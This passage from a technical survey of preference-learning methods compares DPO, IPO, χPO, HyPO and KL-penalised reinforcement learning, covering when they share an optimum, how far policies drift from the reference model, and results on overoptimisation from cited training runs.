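Here λ(x) keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and a(x,y) keeps them from becoming negative. Since λ(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when two responses are compared. The term a(x,y) can differ between responses, so it doesn't cancel, but it is zero for any response with positive probability.

The derivation therefore works if the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. Wang and colleagues require that π_ref give every response nonzero probability, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at zero. In all the cases that meet these requirements, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so restoring a little probability to a response that the policy has dropped always reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the reward.

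| Divergence | f′(u) | f′ as u approaches 0 | Permits the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | log u + 1 | minus infinity | yes |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −1/u | minus infinity | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | minus infinity | yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | minus infinity | yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | no |
| Total variation | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | −½ | no |

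The chi-squared penalty fails because a large but finite reward gap can push a response's probability to zero. In the earlier two-response example, that happened at a gap of 59. A gap of 100 would produce the same policy, so we can't recover the gap from the policy. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty solves this because it makes the slope at zero minus infinity again. Total variation also fails for another reason, which is that its f′ takes only two values and so has no inverse.

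For the divergences that pass, the loss is the DPO loss with f′ in place of the logarithm. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with several of them on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. KL(π‖π_ref) gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied answers. KL(π_ref‖π) gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. Jensen–Shannon gave an accuracy of 66.8% and slightly more varied answers than KL(π‖π_ref). The derivation also works with other divergences, so the usual choice of KL is a practical one.

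### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning both end at the tilted policy for people's actual preferences only if those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. No reward can describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example. The standard reward model makes the same assumption as DPO. If preferences violate it, the two methods would still agree with each other if they could represent any reward and any policy, because they would fit the same wrong reward to the same data.

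The KL penalty gives a formula for the optimum even without Bradley–Terry. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a broader objective in which the reward for a response is Ψ(p) averaged over rival responses, where p is the probability that people prefer the response to the rival and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The optimum is again a tilted policy, with this average as the reward. If Ψ is the log-odds, the objective has the same optimum as DPO, though *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this holds only under Bradley–Terry. Setting Ψ(p) = p gives identity preference optimization (IPO), which does not require Bradley–Terry. The IPO loss is the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and ½.

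The comparisons also have to cover the responses, though not every pair, because comparing A with B and B with C determines the gap between A and C. But if C appears in no comparison, the loss doesn't depend on the policy's probability of C, as the 8-nat policy showed. Reinforcement learning can also be wrong about C, since the reward model's score for it is a guess, but it applies the KL penalty whenever the policy produces C. Gopalan and colleagues discuss an argument by Song and colleagues (2024) that DPO needs a limit on π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that holds for every policy training could reach. Ordinary language models don't guarantee such a limit.

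Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition: the tilted policy must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β.

They argue that otherwise the two methods optimise different objectives. The three-response example contradicts this. At β = 1, the tilted policy makes A more probable than B, although B has the higher reward. The log-ratios still give the correct rewards. Bradley–Terry concerns which response has the higher reward, and that response need not be the more probable one.

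The condition identifies cases where the shared optimum may not be what a developer wants. B overtakes A only when β is below about 0.455. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases, and regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and KL. Their method adds constraints that favour the chosen response, so it aims for a different policy from the one DPO and RLHF share.

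Two methods with the same optimum may not reach it equally well. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can earn more than the tilted policy at the same KL, so the PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum.

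### When the policy class is too small

The remaining condition is that some setting of the weights produces the tilted policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that when none does, DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the comparisons, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result can then depend on which pairs the developer collected.

Their example has three responses, called D, E and F here, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Because θ is the only weight, raising D's probability always lowers E's. If almost all the comparisons are between D and F, the policy can fit them only by raising D's probability, which makes E, the best response, less likely. The table gives the outcomes at β = 1.

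| Method | D (reward 1) | E (reward 2) | F (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons D against F | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons D against E | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning, true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

The first DPO policy is worse than the model it started from. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry and a perfect minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimisation explains this result. Poor coverage doesn't explain it either, because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Reinforcement learning with the same restricted policy maximises the average reward of the policy's own responses, so it can't end below the starting average when the reward is correct.

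*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a general difficulty with DPO, which selects a policy by its fit to preferences rather than by its distance from the optimal tilted policy. A policy can fit the comparisons well and still approximate the tilted policy poorly.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free variable for each response in the data. These variables can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from changing which policy is optimal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This result supports the method, but it doesn't establish that a restricted policy caused DPO's lower score, because extra variables could help for other reasons.

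A reward model can also be too small, in which case the comparison may favour DPO. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the cases with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, judging each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
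| Policy is too small | reinforcement learning at least as good | either can be better |

In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. When only the policy is too small, collecting new comparisons during DPO training doesn't necessarily close the gap between the two methods, even with a sampling method designed to bring DPO closer to the penalised objective.

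Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another reward model as the source of true rewards. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, reinforcement learning did better than an online version of DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The experiments are small, with three runs per setting, but the results agree with the theory.

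They also give a reason to expect the policy to be the limiting factor when the two networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives each token has to reflect the rewards of all the responses that could follow. In the tilted policy, the value of an unfinished response is

β · log E[ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ],

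where the average runs over the ways the reference policy might complete it. A simple reward, such as one point for mentioning a particular fact, can therefore require a complicated policy. To choose the first word well, the policy has to encode how likely the reference model is to mention the fact later.

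## Does DPO keep the policy near the reference model?

DPO often lets the policy move far from the reference model. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two Pythia models for one pass through comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model finished 45 nats from its reference policy, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model finished 69 nats away. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger model's divergence was at least 1.3 nats per token. In Sun and colleagues' PPO runs, on a different model and task, the best win rates came at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. Both studies used LoRA, which trains few weights, but this did not keep the DPO policies close to their references.

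At the optimum in DPO's derivation, the policy stays near the reference policy, because the comparisons determine the reward and β determines how far the policy moves. A finite dataset may not determine the reward, and then β may not limit how far the policy moves. Researchers still describe DPO as a way to stay near the reference policy without reinforcement learning, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) does.

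### One recorded winner per comparison

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss has a unique optimum if every response has a nonzero chance of appearing in the comparisons and a nonzero probability under the reference policy.

Most preference datasets contain a single judgement of each pair, so the recorded winner has won 100% of the time. Collecting a few more judgements doesn't always change this. If 73% of people prefer the better response, there is still about a 21% chance that five independent judges will all agree.

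For a pair with one recorded winner, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. As with a reward model, no finite gap minimises this loss. At β = 0.1, a gap of m = 5 means the two log-ratios differ by 50 nats, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 5 × 10²¹ times what they were under the reference model. The weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067, but it is still positive, so the gradient continues to push the gap wider.

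Reinforcement learning balances the KL penalty against scores from a reward model that is no longer being trained, so the reward gap between two responses is fixed at a finite value. DPO computes this gap from the policy itself, so the gap can keep growing as long as training continues.

Only the shrinking gradient and the end of training limit the movement. Suppose a prompt has two responses, each with its own logit, and training follows the plain gradient in small steps. Starting from zero, the gap after training time t satisfies

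e^m + m = 1 + 2β²t.

At β = 0.1, m reaches 5 at time 7,620 and takes about 145 times as long to reach 10. The next table shows how far the policy moves by time 7,620 for other values of β.

| β | Implicit reward gap | Difference in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 9.6 nats |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 50 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 64 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 7.6 nats |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes how far the policy moves from the reference model, but lowering it again to 0.001 makes the policy move much less. This happens because β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β acts like a low learning rate. Adam rescales the updates, which removes part of this effect. It also offsets part of the slowdown as the implicit reward gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, so the main limit on how far the policy moves is the length of the run.

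### A penalty that fades with distance

Early in training, the DPO loss does contain something close to a KL penalty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain this by expanding the loss around m = 0, where the policy equals the reference:

−log σ(m) ≈ log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

The second term rewards a wider gap, while the third, squared term penalises it. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref).

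This penalty disappears as the policy moves away from the reference model. The approximation reaches its minimum at m = 2 and then rises, but the true loss keeps falling as m increases. At m = 5, the approximation gives 1.32, while the true loss is 0.0067.

The responses in a DPO dataset also don't come from the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of this in a problem with four possible actions, comparing the true KL gradient with the gradient of the squared term averaged over the reference policy's actions. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large and the policy was close to the reference. At small β their directions differed and could even be opposed.

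### A fixed target for the gap

According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Azar and colleagues (2023), who proposed IPO, argued that DPO overfits the comparisons and ignores the KL term when preferences are certain or nearly certain.

DPO treats the log-odds of a preference as a reward gap. Going from 50% to 51% agreement adds 0.04 to the log-odds, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. No finite β can offset an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response.

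IPO uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a response that always wins, the squared loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is ½, so the log-ratios differ by 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the gap exceeds ½, the gradient changes sign and reduces the gap. Suppose the reference policy gives the winning response a probability of 1% and the losing one 99%. IPO's optimum then gives the winner 60% at β = 0.1 and 1.6% at β = 1. Under DPO, the winner's probability approaches 100% at both values of β.

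Azar and colleagues also tested the DPO and IPO losses on a small synthetic problem. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that DPO was prone to overfitting in this test and that IPO could avoid it.

The fixed target is the same however much more probable the rejected response is under the reference model, so reaching it may not correct the ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred response by more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the rejected response more probable. At β = 0.1, this happens when the rejected response is more than 148 times as probable as the preferred one under the reference model. Long responses can easily differ by that much. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less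 probable in one response than in the other, the other response is about 170 times as probable overall.

Like DPO, IPO also leaves both recorded responses free to lose probability together to responses that appear in no comparison.

### Responses outside the data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss may determine little about the policy. Its example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory comparisons. One comparison prefers y₁ to y₂, the other prefers y₂ to y₁, and neither includes y₃.

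With the contradictory preferences, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is zero. If the reference policy makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) therefore have the same loss, and the policy can keep moving towards (0, 0, 1) without changing it. If the reference policy is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the KL divergence from it is 0.01 nats for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and approaches 4.6 nats as the policy approaches (0, 0, 1).

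The loss doesn't determine which of these policies training reaches, so the result depends on the training procedure. If each response had its own logit, the updates from the two comparisons would cancel and the policy would stay at the reference. In a language model, updates for other prompts change the same weights, so y₃ can gain probability even though it isn't preferred in any comparison.

The same freedom exists in any realistic dataset, because there are far more possible responses than comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated it with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations and then on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops widening the gap once it reaches 1) all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed the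 probability differently. A single comparison exaggerates the problem, but the experiment shows that a larger β doesn't necessarily remove it.

Song and colleagues turn this into a comparison with reinforcement learning. The KL-penalised optimum must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. If learned rewards always lie between −R and R, the gain in reward is at most 2R, so

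KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. It applies whether or not the rewards are correct.

DPO has no such limit, even when its implicit rewards are almost exactly right on the reference policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each and a third response zero, and the true reward of the first two is zero. If β = 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the first two are 0.01 too low, the trained policy gives each of them a probability of 45.2%. The third receives the remaining 9.5%, so KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but if the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, the divergence would still be about 4 nats.

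DPO needs a limit on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every policy it might produce, a condition Song and colleagues call global coverage. They prove that IPO can also fail without it, whereas reinforcement learning needs the limit only for policies within its KL bound. They acknowledge that this advantage of reinforcement learning is not absolute, because a policy with a small KL can still have an enormous ratio on a rare response.

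### When preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen response often falls along with that of the rejected one. The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, each measured against the reference model. At β = 0.1, if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 from its reference value and the rejected one's by 70, the implicit reward gap is 5, but the chosen response is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model.

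Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

−KL(π_ref‖π),

which is negative for any policy other than the reference. Song and colleagues object that both responses in a pair more realistically come from the reference policy. In that case, only the average log-ratio over chosen and rejected responses has to fall, and the chosen ones could still become more likely.

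Nguyen and colleagues identify another cause. When the responses come from the reference policy, the gradient of the squared term in their expansion has an extra part that lowers the probability of all the recorded responses, including the preferred ones. Its strength is proportional to KL(π_ref‖π), so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

Whether the decline is harmful depends on where the probability goes. Suppose three possible answers cite zero, one or two sources, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The data compare only the first two, and 73% of people prefer the answer with one source. If the policy has a single weight for the number of sources, DPO's optimum at β = 0.5 is:

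| Sources | In the data | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 33% | 2% |
| 1 | yes, preferred | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | no | 33% | 87% |

The preferred answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. The policy has generalised correctly if people like two sources even more than one, but it has overoptimised if they find two excessive. We can't tell which from the data.

Song and colleagues showed the favourable case with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, preferred responses in the data became less likely and the best response became more likely. Extrapolation was reliable because the true reward was a linear function of the same features. With human preferences, a feature such as length may help only up to a point.

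### What happened in training runs

Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out prompts.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, under all three losses. In runs with a small β, the win rate usually peaked after about 25% of the first pass through the data, then declined while KL continued to rise. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also described these win rates well, though a quadratic in the square root of KL was about as accurate.

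The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model overoptimised less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. IPO generally produced a lower KL than the other losses at the same β. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument, but IPO's drift in the small recurrent network shows that a fixed target doesn't solve the problem of unrecorded responses.

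A preference for longer text does not fully explain the overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated some 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a length penalty, the trade-off between KL and win rate changed, but performance still declined at high KL. They saw similar declines with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

These were small models even in 2024, and a language model judged the results. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2025 with Llama 3.2 3B, scoring summaries with a separate reward model that served as the gold standard. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data. The problem therefore extends beyond Pythia, but neither study shows how quickly it appears in much larger models.

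Sampling from the current policy reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues in which both online and offline methods overoptimised, but offline methods deteriorated more. Tang and colleagues concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. Song and colleagues proved that poor coverage can cause failure, but this finding is evidence that it is not the whole explanation.

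### Early stopping in DPO practice

Published DPO recipes restrict training through settings other than β, such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues describe one pass at β = 0.05 as a standard configuration. Rafailov and colleagues also used one pass, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. These are research settings, and commercial developers may use different ones.

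One pass through the training data can still be too long. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, a pass took about 720 steps of 128 comparisons each. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 150 steps, so a quarter of the way through, around step 180, a run had used only about a sixth of its total learning rate summed over steps. A low learning rate and a gradual start can delay the peak, but they can't be used to tell when a run has reached it.

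The usual signals for choosing a checkpoint don't help much. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and either its DPO loss or how often its implicit rewards ranked the preferred response first. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A policy can get better at classifying recorded pairs while its own responses get worse.

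To find when the win rate peaks, a developer has to generate responses from several checkpoints and have people, a language model or a separate reward model judge them. Measuring KL(π‖π_ref) also requires fresh responses. KL(π_ref‖π) takes less compute to estimate because it needs only stored responses from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates also rose and then fell with an approximation of this divergence, but they did not test it as a stopping rule.

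### Changing the loss

Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z for the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

z + log z.

This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model, compared with e^(R/β) times under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. The loss also caps the implicit reward gap at 2R in either direction, so a pair with one recorded winner stops contributing to the gradient once its gap reaches the cap.

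*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data do not cover every possible policy. The proof assumes that the implicit reward gap between any two responses is bounded, including responses outside the data. The loss caps this gap only for recorded pairs, so training may not satisfy the assumption.

Another fix adds a likelihood term that rewards the policy for keeping certain responses probable. If those responses come from the reference policy, this is equivalent to penalising KL(π_ref‖π). The term helps stop recorded responses from becoming less probable, but it only weakly penalises the policy for making new responses more probable. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that the term can fail to prevent overoptimisation unless the set of available policies is convex, a condition that language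 models don't meet.

Nguyen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which reweights stored responses to imitate samples from the current policy. They multiply each pair's loss by

[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

with a cap on large values. If both responses become e¹⁰ times less likely, the weight is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the pair has almost no further effect. Their method therefore stops training on each pair separately. At β = 0.01, it kept the square root of KL near 5.5, which corresponds to about 30 nats, and avoided the later decline. They compare this effect to early stopping, although it needs no validation set. It doesn't restore probability that the recorded responses have already lost.

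The same study compared these methods on Llama 3.2 3B after one pass at β = 0.05. The first results column gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are general tests of chat quality.

| Method | Dialogue win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
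| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Ordinary DPO did better than three of the four modified versions on dialogue and MT-Bench. Importance sampling beat ordinary DPO throughout, but by only 3 percentage points on dialogue. The modifications made more difference in the two-pass summarisation runs at β = 0.01, where χPO was the only earlier method to avoid overoptimisation. A short run with a moderate β may therefore provide much of the protection against overoptimisation that these methods offer.

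### Adding fresh samples

The most direct fix is to measure the divergence on the policy's own responses. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on stored comparisons and adds an explicit penalty on KL(π‖π_ref), estimated from responses newly sampled from the policy. It needs neither labels for these responses nor a reward model.

They compared the two methods on the Reddit summaries, with three runs for each model and GPT-4 as judge.

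| Policy | DPO: KL | HyPO: KL | DPO: win rate | HyPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats | 44.4% | 50.5% |

HyPO also drifted less from the reference model than DPO when the larger model was trained for five passes. On Llama 3 8B, with training limited to the last four layers, DPO reduced the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, 30.7% against 28.4% for DPO.

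Generating responses during training makes HyPO more complex than DPO. HyPO also scored below published PPO results on the summaries, and Song and colleagues think this may mean that their coverage theory doesn't explain every advantage of reinforcement learning. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses. A developer who has a reward model could use it to label pairs of fresh responses and train DPO on those. This online version gives the policy feedback on the responses it now produces, whereas HyPO only discourages the policy from moving towards them.
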